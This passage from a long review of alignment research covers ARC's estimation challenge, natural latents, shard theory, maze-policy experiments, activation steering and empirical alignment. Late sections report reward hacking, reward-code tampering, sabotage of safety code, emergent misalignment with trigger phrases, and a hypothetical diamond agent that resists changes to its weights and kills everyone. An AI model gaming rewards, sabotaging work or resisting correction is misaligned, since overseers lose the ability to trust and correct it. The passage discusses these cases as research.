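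*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by another contestant, jamesrahenry (2026), surveys the published entries with help from a language model. It describes two entries from a group called Team Puffi. One was purely mechanistic, and its error at layer 32 was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of the fourth-order method, using about 1/200 of the fourth-order method's compute. Its error was still 7.94 times that of sampling with well-spaced inputs on the same networks. The other was a hybrid that used a mechanistic estimate of the ninth layer to correct the results of sampling. The correction reduced the final error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

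Published entries may not be typical of all entries. The first edition of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, mentions a contestant who counted 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented. Two entries at the top of the public leaderboard had errors lower than any published technique could explain, and they disappeared after AIcrowd rescored the submissions. AIcrowd had not announced the official Phase 1 results when it opened Phase 2.

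For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower in order to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. If the conjecture about depth is right, the error depends on the ratio of layers to width:

| Networks | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 2 | 1/128 | Cumulant propagation ahead by a factor of around 1,000 |
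| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | Cumulant propagation ahead by a factor of 10 to 100 |
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Cumulant propagation behind at fourth order |
| Challenge, Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Variations of sampling tended to do best |
| Challenge, Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Submissions close on 17 October 2026 |

Phase 2 has the same ratio as the four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation had already beaten sampling. A win by a mechanistic method would therefore be weaker evidence for ARC's approach than one in Phase 1 would have been, unless the method also worked well on deeper networks. The organisers still expect 16 layers to be a challenge.

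Phase 2 offers $100,000 in prizes, including $20,000 for the best algorithmic contribution rather than the best score. ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it will award the $20,000 at its own discretion and is most interested in mechanistic methods.

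## Natural abstractions: whether different minds learn the same concepts

Wentworth's program depends on the hope that a developer could find a human concept, such as what the user wants, inside a trained network and make it the network's goal. ARC, by contrast, doesn't need its explanations to make sense to people.

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims:

1. The physical world allows compact summaries of what matters at a distance.
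2. Many kinds of learning system arrive at roughly the same summaries.
3. The concepts people use in everyday thought are among those summaries.

Hardly anyone disputes that the world allows compact summaries. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each of its hairs is moving. It is less certain that different learners will use the same summaries, because the same facts can be summarised in many ways. For example, one learner might track a spinning gear's speed and temperature, while another could track the speed multiplied by the square root of the temperature. If learners chose freely among such mixtures, they would rarely agree. Even if AI systems did agree, they might use summaries that no human has thought of.

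### What survives at a distance

Wentworth often uses the example of a gas in a closed box. Suppose someone measures the position and velocity of every molecule as precisely as possible. Each collision between molecules magnifies the measurement errors, so almost all of the measurements soon become useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful because they don't change, and together they determine the temperature, density and pressure. A superintelligence that couldn't simulate every molecule would have to rely on the same few quantities as a physics student.

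Wentworth generalises this example in *The Telephone Theorem*, which is named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Each whisper can lose information about the original message but cannot add any. The remaining information cannot fall below zero, so it must level off, after which each player passes on nearly all of it. Wentworth proves that information passes from one message to the next without loss only if some feature of the first exactly determines a feature of the second. For example, the players might garble every word but preserve the length of the message. In a physical system, the messages could be the layers of air between a toaster and a distant thermometer.

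An average can carry information even when no single object does. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two copies of each piece, and so on, with a typical error of one millimetre per cut. Individual strings drift further from the original length with every round. The average length drifts less each round because more errors cancel out, and its typical error stays below a millimetre no matter how many rounds there are.

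In a comment on the essay, a reader offered an "uncharitable summary": the theorem shows little more than that uncertainty about the original message eventually stops growing. The reader saw no method for finding the quantities that carry the information, such as temperature or average length. This criticism is largely fair, because the summary in the theorem is a full list of how probable each original message is, and that list need not be short.

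### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two distant regions of a gas. They call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one region of the gas by examining the other.
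- Redundancy: either part is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A thermometer gives the same reading in both regions.

Few real cases meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow a small error ε, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Approximate mediation means that X₁ and X₂ share at most ε bits of information once Λ is known. Approximate redundancy means that someone who sees only one part has at most ε bits of uncertainty left about Λ, written H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε.

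A latent that contains a lot of information, such as the exact state of every molecule, easily satisfies mediation, while one that contains almost none easily satisfies redundancy. For many pairs X₁ and X₂, no latent satisfies both conditions. An earlier essay, also called *Natural Latents*, suggests that the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs.

### A coin flipped in two batches

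Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads, Λ, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Someone flips the coin 50 times, giving results X₁, then another 50 times, giving results X₂.

Mediation holds exactly. Someone who doesn't know the bias and sees mostly heads in the first batch should expect mostly heads in the second. Once they know the bias is 0.8, they can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first.

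Redundancy holds almost exactly. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. A typical batch from the 0.8 coin has 40 heads and 10 tails, which gives odds of 4³⁰ to one, or more than a billion billion to one. Batches with fewer heads leave more doubt, and the table averages over all possible batches.

| Flips in each batch | Mediation error | Uncertainty about the bias after one batch | Chance that the best guess is wrong |
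| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.72 bits | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.065 bits | 2% |
| 50 | 0 | 0.000005 bits | about 1 in 770,000 |

The coin's bias is a poor natural latent with one flip per batch but a nearly perfect one with 50. For the same reason, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two groups of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observations.

If the bias can be any number from 0 to 1, it can't be recovered exactly from a finite batch of flips. Wentworth and Lorell consider this case with 1,000 flips per batch and try to recover the median instead, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. One batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other batch's median, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair.

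### Translating between two minds

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is about two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent that satisfies mediation, but the two latents may be very different. They prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

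A natural latent is enough because fixing the value of Bob's latent also fixes Alice's. Once Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice can calculate her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and both calculations always give the same answer. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Alice's latent can take only one value.

To see why the redundancy condition is necessary, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This is allowed because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

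The theorem also covers approximate cases. If Bob's latent has a mediation error of ε₁ and Alice's has a redundancy error of ε₂, someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. For the coin with 50 flips per batch, this bound is about 0.00001 bits if Bob's latent mediates exactly. Even if Bob thinks about the coin's shape and the distribution of its metal, and never about probabilities, his description determines the bias as long as it explains everything the two batches have in common.

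Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to science. Suppose an old theory used natural latents and correctly predicted two parts of the world. Its concepts will then be functions of the concepts in any new theory that explains how those two parts are connected.

But the theorem doesn't show that Bob has a separate concept of the bias. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons why many systems might have one. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, which makes it useful to a system that can pass on only a little information. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input.

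### What critics found in 2023

In 2023 several alignment researchers published detailed critiques of the program's earlier mathematics. They considered the question important and liked some of Wentworth's intuitions, but found that his theorems supported his claims much less than his writing implied. He had mentioned a proof that natural abstractions lead to a convenient family of probability distributions. The proof turned out to be wrong, and he told the critics he thought there was an 80% chance the claim itself was false.

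Their clearest objection was that the theorems applied only in infinite limits. A gear's speed matters to people nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distance doesn't help explain why people have a concept of it. Another of Wentworth's results required infinitely many variables, and one critic asked what it implied about the concept of a window, since there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed that the finite cases mattered most and later admitted that they were harder than he had expected. This objection doesn't apply to the 2025 theorem, which needs only two observables and gives explicit error bounds.

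The critics also pointed out that the definitions depend on how one divides the world. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, so either particle's position shows which side both are on. This redundancy can disappear if a physicist instead describes them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, although nothing physical has changed. Wentworth replied that physics favours dividing the world into local regions, because influences spread through space step by step. The critics doubted that this would always determine the division, and the 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on it.

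A third problem is that information theory doesn't account for how much computation it takes to extract information. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Similarly, a human concept could be a function of a network's latents that researchers might never manage to extract. Wentworth accepted this criticism completely in 2023. The 2025 theorem still covers only information, so it doesn't rule this out.

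It is also unclear why short summaries exist. One critic argued that a theorem Wentworth relied on here nearly assumed its conclusion, because it supposed that a short summary of the data existed. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. The 2025 paper gives the exact condition under which two observables have a natural latent, but doesn't show that ordinary objects meet it. The critic guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow a huge number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which ones it used.

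Finally, the critics worried that two years had passed without major experiments in a program meant to test an empirical hypothesis. Wentworth had made some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. The 2025 paper is purely theoretical.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has similar aims to natural latents but allows for many concepts at different levels. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk. Each visitor arrives with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches.

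Suppose the answers about fluid mechanics and population dynamics fill 100 pages each, and both include the same 40 pages on differential equations. If each subject has its own complete notebook, a visitor who asks about both needs 200 pages. Moving the shared material to a third notebook reduces this to 160, and a visitor who asks about only one subject still needs 100. The arrangement that requires the fewest pages therefore puts the shared idea in its own notebook, which corresponds to a latent in Eisenstat's theory.

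A condensation is perfect if the clerk never fetches more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that if two people organise the same answers almost perfectly, their latents approximately correspond. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. In the coin example, a condensation would put the bias in a notebook that the clerk always fetches and each flip in its own notebook, whereas natural latents leave out the separate flips.

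Some of the objections to natural latents also apply to condensation. Demski writes that condensation completely ignores how much computation is needed, and that some sets of questions have no perfect condensation, even approximately. He also finds the tagging rule artificial. In *Condensation and Relevance* he notes that both theories assume two agents already agree about a few variables, and try to show from this that the agents will have corresponding concepts.

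### Whether trained models converge

The best-known evidence of convergence comes from outside Wentworth's program. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which states that networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. A network represents each input internally as a long list of numbers. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues tested whether different models place similar inputs close together. For example, researchers can give pictures to one network and their captions to another, then count how many of each picture's nearest neighbours match those of its caption.

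Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts converge. They also point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must already have a good idea of what the word could refer to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers do not agree on what the models are converging towards.

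Later work has disputed how far the similarity goes. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that model size and the way researchers combine comparisons between many pairs of layers both raise the usual similarity scores, even without any real match. They corrected for this by shuffling the inputs to remove any real match, and using the resulting scores as a baseline. After the correction, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with model size, but measures based on neighbours kept rising. Larger models' representations were increasingly alike in which inputs were close together, but not in how far apart the inputs were.

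*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) add that applying the correction to the highest score across layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity. They conclude that overall convergence is still an open question.

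Matching neighbours might be enough for Wentworth's purposes. Two models that both place dogs near wolves could share the concept of a dog even if the distances differ. But none of these scores measures mediation or redundancy, so none shows that the models share natural latents.

Even real agreement between models may only reflect human choices in their training data, since people use human concepts to decide what to write about and photograph. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) favours an explanation of this kind. It compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, using a standard measure of overall similarity on which 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data. It also found that the models were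 most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems, where their reasoning tended to fail.

The comparison with untrained models is hard to interpret. Gröger and colleagues found that the same measure can give misleadingly high scores, and a network with random weights may look similar to another simply because neither has changed the input much. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more general doubt that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may require examining how models use their representations in tasks.

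AlphaZero is a partial counterexample to the claim that different systems learn the same concepts only because they share human data. It learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, yet researchers still found human chess concepts in it. But chess is a narrow domain whose rules people invented. A harder test would be to look for human concepts in a system trained on raw sensor recordings that nobody had selected or labelled. Some evidence against convergence comes from models trained on the same data. When researchers trained one language model several times, the copies generalised differently to new tasks. Small networks trained on abstract algebra learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and data order.

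### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth argues that developers with good enough tools for reading a network could align it directly and skip the complicated training schemes. He calls this retargeting the search. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* breaks it into steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept of the alignment target, such as human values or the user's intention.
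2. Find its search process, the part that takes a goal and works out how to achieve it.
3. Rewire the search process so that its goal is the chosen concept.

Natural latents are meant to help with the first step by giving researchers a mathematical description of what to look for. Physical concepts fit this description best. It is less clear how the description would cover a concept like the number three, since no single object in a group of three reveals how many there are.

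The main objection to retargeting is that a network may not have a separate search process. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, and most of its skill would lie in the rules of thumb that suggested those plans. Such rules may work for only one goal. The chess program Stockfish does have a search process, but much of its strength comes from estimating whether a move leads to a win. Those estimates would be little help if someone redirected the search to keep as many pawns as possible.

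Wentworth replied in a follow-up on general-purpose search. He expects a network to break problems into smaller ones and to have general methods for inventing rules of thumb for a new goal, rather than to try every plan. Other rules of thumb depend on the environment but serve many goals. For instance, knowing which roads connect two cities helps with almost any journey between them. He accepts that most of the remaining alignment work would be in specifying the problem for the search to solve.

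This reply makes retargeting plausible for a system that has learned to pursue many different goals, but it doesn't establish that training produces such systems. The plan also needs very good tools, because it has to locate both the search process and the concept exactly. A crude tool might be enough in debate, where an AI system could use it to warn the judge that its opponent seems to be thinking about pathogens.

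A network's concept of human values may also be too vague to serve as a goal. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that a network might represent human values only as precisely as its training required, even if a weak form of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. A powerful search for plans that fit this concept could then find one that people would hate.

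## Shard theory: how training might form values

Shard theory is about how training gives a network goals, whereas retargeting the search would change a network's goal after training. The host of AXRP (2023), interviewing Pope, described the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with the learning a person does within a lifetime.

### What reward does to a network

Textbooks usually describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward. In 2022 Turner argued that this gives the wrong idea of what a trained system will want. The training algorithm uses reward to decide how to change the weights, and nothing in the network has to represent reward at all. In the simplest policy gradient method, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, the change in the weights w after one action is

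Δw = η · R · ∇log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to action a in situation s, and ∇log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. R is the reward and η is a small fixed step size. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a robot gets a reward for walking up to diamonds. Whether it approaches an object depends on two weights, one that counts only when it sees a diamond and one that counts only when it sees something shiny. The robot adds up whichever weights count and turns the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both weights start at 0, so it approaches half the time. With a step size of 1, training might go like this:

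1. The robot approaches a diamond, which is also shiny, and gets a reward of 1. Both weights rise to 0.5, and its chance of approaching a diamond rises to 73%.
2. Its chance of approaching a piece of glass rises too, to 62%, because glass is shiny.
3. It approaches some glass and gets a reward of −1. Only the shininess weight counted, so only that weight falls, to 0.12. The robot now approaches glass 53% of the time and diamonds 65% of the time.

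More training of this kind widens the gap. In an empty room, neither weight affects what the robot does. A shard is a far more complicated version of the diamond weight, but both depend on context because reward mostly changes the computations that were active when the robot acted.

Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Later the robot works out that the button changes its own weights. It could press the button itself, but training has strengthened its decisions about rubbish, and pressing the button would train it to press the button more and collect less rubbish. Nothing in the example makes the robot want reward. Turner defines an agent as optimising reward if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He expected few agents to do this.

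One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should favour agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal that is the only red object in the room, training selects for going to red objects just as strongly as for wanting reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't try to have as many as possible.

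Critics reply that his argument covers only a narrow class of algorithms. A system that predicts the consequences of its actions and searches for the plan with the most reward aims at reward, and simple updates like the one above might build such a planner inside a network. Turner accepts that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search for reward. His argument therefore shows that training doesn't automatically produce systems that aim at reward, but it can't establish how often training will produce them.

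### From urges to stable values

Pope and Turner's essay on human values uses the example of a baby that likes juice. As *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* retells it, the baby learns to grab the juice pouch, then to move around looking for it, and eventually to keep track of where it might be. Each of these grows stronger because it helps the baby get juice. In this account, adult values are large collections of such learned, context-dependent habits of thought.

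Pope and Turner argue that genes could not contain these values ready-made. A person's concept of death forms through learning, at an unpredictable place in the brain, so genes cannot specify its location and link it to fear. Readers objected that twin studies find political attitudes to be partly heritable. The reply was that genes can influence how a brain learns without encoding what it learns, just as a talent for mathematics can be inherited even though genes don't encode algebra.

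Several shards may be active at once, and each makes particular plans more or less likely. Neuroscientists had already described something similar in the lamprey, an eel-like fish. Different parts of its brain handle different behaviours, such as fleeing or attaching to a rock, and a central structure gives control to whichever signal is strongest. One reader took the resemblance as support for shard theory. A critic thought that almost everything true in the theory had appeared elsewhere under other names.

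Turner works through a full example in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. The aim is an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, which tests whether developers can instil a chosen value without having to say what people value. (The AI kills everyone along the way, which the exercise allows.) The story has six stages:

1. The model learns from pictures, text and recordings of human behaviour, and forms a concept of a diamond. Turner relies here on the natural abstraction hypothesis.
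2. Trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects put in their place, so that its behaviour comes to depend on diamonds rather than on shiny things in general.
3. They set harder tasks, such as mazes and chess, with a diamond at the end of each. The diamond shard is useful every time, so it grows most. Weaker shards form for playing games and pleasing people, along with a stronger one for gaining power.
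4. They offer gambles. Taking two certain diamonds earns a negative reward, while taking a 50% chance of five earns a positive one. This teaches the agent to prefer more diamonds on average.
5. The agent comes to understand its own training. Since it mainly wants diamonds, it avoids any change to its weights that would lead to fewer of them.
6. Its shards settle their remaining conflicts. An urge to look at a nearby diamond might cost the agent a brief chance to get 100 more. If it fetches the 100 first and looks afterwards, both urges do better, so the agent rewrites itself to follow one consistent set of preferences.

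To do this with a human value, a developer would need to know how training produces learned values, which is what the program aims to explain. With a good enough explanation, nobody would have to write down a perfect objective. A powerful search for plans would find the errors in any written objective, but in the diamond story the rewards only have to be mostly right in the situations that come up in training, and an occasional mistaken reward does little harm.

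### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experiment on shards inside a network. It examines a network that another group had trained, which has 3.5 million parameters, takes a picture of a whole maze as input and moves a mouse through the maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right, and reaching it earned a reward of 10. The rewards therefore could not distinguish between going to the cheese and going to the corner.

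When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the two at a fork. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the mouse's choice correctly 82.4% of the time.

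One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after accounting for the number of steps between them. A planner that only minimized the time to reach its reward would ignore this distance, since the mouse can't walk through walls. Turner had predicted the effect from shard theory before the project began, reasoning that seeing the cheese close by would activate the mouse's tendency to go to it. The team also predicted that the mouse would be less likely to choose the cheese at forks far from the corner, because these looked less like its training. In an early analysis that accounted for other distances, the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese at those forks.

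Next, the researchers looked inside the network for the source of its pull toward the cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. By moving the cheese, they found 11 channels whose high values moved with it. They tested these channels by running the network on one maze while replacing the numbers in all 11 with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not only, by carrying the location of the cheese.

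They then tried to control the mouse without retraining the network. In one method, they raised a single number in channel 55 at a chosen location. In another, they calculated a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting its activations for the same maze without cheese. They also calculated a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version whose top-right end was higher.

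| Change to the activations | Effect on the mouse |
| --- | --- |
| One number in channel 55 set to 5.5 | Often went to the chosen location; average path score 0.647 |
| One number in each of the 11 channels set to 1.0 | Slightly easier to direct; average path score 0.695 |
| Cheese vector subtracted | Typical chance of turning towards the cheese at a fork fell from 81% to 3% |
| Cheese vector added | Almost none |
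| Top-right vector added | More likely to head for the corner |
| Top-right vector subtracted | No less likely to head for the corner |

The path score is the typical probability of each correct step towards the chosen location, averaged over every open square in 13-by-13 mazes. Moving the real cheese directed the mouse better than either edit did, so the network must also use signals that the researchers did not find.

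Changing one number out of 32,768 made the mouse walk somewhere else, which Turner described as a local form of retargeting the search. But it's not clear that the edits changed the network's goals. The team first thought that the cheese vector might contain a general desire for cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more strongly, but it didn't. The vector also worked in a different maze only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. It seems to have hidden the cheese from the rest of the network. A reader raised the same doubt about channel 55, which might only record where the cheese is.

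The behaviour at the forks is better evidence for shard theory, because the balance between the pull toward the cheese and the pull toward the corner shifted with the surroundings in a partly predictable way. Even there, these two pulls did not fully explain what the mouse did. In several mazes it stopped well short of the corner, and the researchers at first dismissed these cases as exceptions.

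### Activation steering

Changing a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations is now called activation steering. Other researchers had extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022, and work on finding a "truth" direction in such models gave Turner the idea for the cheese vector. After seeing it work in a few mazes, he conjectured that equally simple additions could change properties that matter for alignment, such as niceness, in much larger models. He gave a 60% chance that the technique could quickly change or remove a language model's values.

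In August 2023 Turner and colleagues published a version for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In one example, they subtracted the model's activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference as the model continued a hostile sentence, which made the continuation kinder. Versions for larger models followed, and these and independent work by other groups grew into a research field. Turner considers the conjecture his most successful prediction.

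Steering is a real success for the researchers but only weak evidence for their theory. It works if a network represents something as a direction in its activations and later layers use that direction, however the direction got there. GPT-2 learned by predicting text, with no reinforcement learning, and a vector that makes it talk about weddings works in the same way as one that makes it kinder, even though a topic of conversation is not a value. One result from the maze network is closer to the theory. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, as one would expect if the two pulls were fairly separate.

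### Would shards survive reflection?

Even sympathetic readers complained that shard theory was too vague. One asked how many neurons make up a shard, whether the number changes over time and whether neurons move between shards during training. Nobody has answered these questions, because a shard, unlike the LLC or a natural latent, has no mathematical definition. Without one, a researcher can explain almost any behaviour afterwards by naming a shard for it. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* lists among its open questions two that a map from training to values would have to answer: how to make sure that the diamond shard forms, and how to make sure that other shards don't remove it.

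Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticized the diamond story in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued that training on nothing but diamonds would produce a stupid robot, and that tasks hard enough to make it intelligent would also teach it goals like understanding the world or saving memory. Turner answered that his training already included hard tasks, and that other shards could exist as long as the diamond shard was strong. Soares also expected the agent to learn to like glitter, cut stones or being near diamonds. Turner agreed that this was a main way the story could fail, but thought fairly simple changes to the training might prevent it.

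Their deeper disagreement is about what happens when the agent starts to think about its own values. Soares points out that most people could not kill a hundred thousand people one after another, yet some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant strangers, or to care less about the people in front of them. People also don't always side with their strongest feeling. A person may love mocking their opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet on reflection keep the unease and give up the mockery. So even if training makes the diamond shard the strongest, Soares sees no reason to expect that the agent will settle on diamonds.

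Turner replies that an agent which mostly chooses plans by how many diamonds they produce will judge plans for changing itself the same way, and will reject a future self that makes no diamonds. He thinks feelings like the pleasure of mockery lose influence on reflection because they directly conflict with other strong values. This is a good argument if the diamond shard is in control when the agent reflects, but training that made the shard dominant in mazes may not have made it dominant when the agent thinks about itself. One reader of the exchange expected reflection to favour the shards most closely tied to planning, such as those for doing science or seeking power. The rest would be like a person's urge for ice cream, which they plan around but don't consider a moral value. Another reader suggested treating reflection as one more context and rewarding the agent when its reflection leads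 it to diamonds.

Soares added that MIRI had posed the problem to find out how to make a system definitely pursue one simple thing, so an AI that merely makes some diamonds doesn't solve it. Turner never claimed to have solved it. He thinks building a pure maximiser of a single quantity is an unnatural aim and a bad choice of problem.

Humans are the only available test case, and the readers disagreed about what they show. One pointed out that people have kept having children as they have become more intelligent and powerful, although evolution gave them many urges rather than a single desire for descendants. Another replied that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, partly because contraception lets them satisfy some of those urges without the others. That seems to be evidence against the diamond story, since a powerful AI would have far more ways to separate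 things that went together in training.

A third reader proposed building the map by brute force, by training a million agents with different rewards, seeing which ones come closest to valuing diamonds, and repeating. The same reader noted that the agents that look best might just be better liars. In the diamond story, the diamond shard forms before the agent knows anything about its training, which is meant to rule out lying. But the agent begins as a very large model that has already learned from a huge amount of data. If the data include text about how people train AI, the agent could know about its training from the start.

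### What language models have shown since

Turner made a similar admission in 2025. He had argued that reward-seeking would be hard to reinforce because an agent early in reinforcement learning has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. He now accepts that a language model has read about reward long before reinforcement learning begins. Models that reason explicitly about their reward therefore conflict with one of his original arguments, and he considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022.

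They don't yet refute his main claim. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may want reward for its own sake, but it may also want reward for some other purpose, be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or be copying how people write about AI. Turner puts more weight on an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on increasingly dishonest tasks, ending with one where it could edit the code that calculated its reward. The model edited that code in well under 1% of trials, but a model without the training never did, so the training had some effect in the direction he thought unlikely. He has said he would be proved wrong by a system that, after ordinary reinforcement learning, chooses reward over the completed task more than 70% of the time and tries to influence the reward signal itself.

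Most of what people call reward hacking shows little about whether a model values its score. For example, a model asked to write a program may find an unintended way to score well by producing one that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that this kind of cheating can lead to other misconduct. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive and sometimes sabotaged code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct did not appear.

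Shard theory predicts that the reasons behind an action matter, because reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the action. Here the same cheating earned the same reward but had very different consequences depending on whether the model understood it as breaking the rules. Shard theory did not predict the sabotage, but I know of no result on language models that fits the theory's central mechanism better.

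In a related experiment in early 2025, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o, without reinforcement learning, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. Shard theory allows this result but gave no reason to expect it. Because the theory describes values as context-dependent, a reader might well have expected bad behaviour only in code. Two variations of the experiment fit the theory better. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, the model learned to write it without giving malicious answers to other questions. When the flawed code appeared in training only after a trigger phrase, the model gave malicious answers only when that phrase was present.

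Many researchers now explain such results in terms of personas. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of character by learning to predict human writing, and later training makes some of them more likely to appear. Writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user is what a malicious character would do, so training on it makes the model act like that character in other situations too. OpenAI researchers found support for this in GPT-4o's activations, where one direction was most active on text from morally dubious characters. Steering the model along this direction increased the misconduct, and steering the opposite way reduced it.

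This conflicts with shard theory's account of where values come from. In the diamond story, rewards build values piece by piece from simple urges, whereas a persona starts with its traits already combined because people wrote about characters who had them. Even if a persona is a very broad shard that reinforcement merely strengthens, the history of reinforcement would explain only which character a model plays. A developer trying to predict the model's values would also have to know what the text had taught it about that character.

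## The case for aligning models without such a theory

The four theory programs have so far had little effect on the models that AI companies sell, but leading models became much better behaved during 2025, by Anthropic's measurements. Many alignment researchers think progress comes from finding a failure, trying fixes and measuring the results, and that they can use a fix without knowing why it works.

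### Engineering before theory

In 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi told a machine learning conference that the field had become a kind of alchemy. Yann LeCun replied, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the aeroplane preceded aerodynamics. He thinks this is because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it has practical importance. He also thinks that insisting on theory can do harm. Although neural networks worked, researchers abandoned them for over ten years in favour of methods with proofs, because training was not guaranteed to converge.

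LeCun was writing about making networks work, not about making them safe. Engineers could learn from a burst steam engine because they could see the failure and build another. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from history. Comparing AI to earlier powerful and dangerous technologies, they argue that a shallow, empirical understanding will not be enough to get through its arrival safely.

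Some researchers want to solve alignment in advance by reasoning alone, because nobody could safely spend decades experimenting on a dangerously capable system. In *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022), Beren Millidge answers that most fields have failed dismally without a constant stream of new evidence. This objection is serious for natural abstractions, but less so for singular learning theory and ARC's work, which include experiments.

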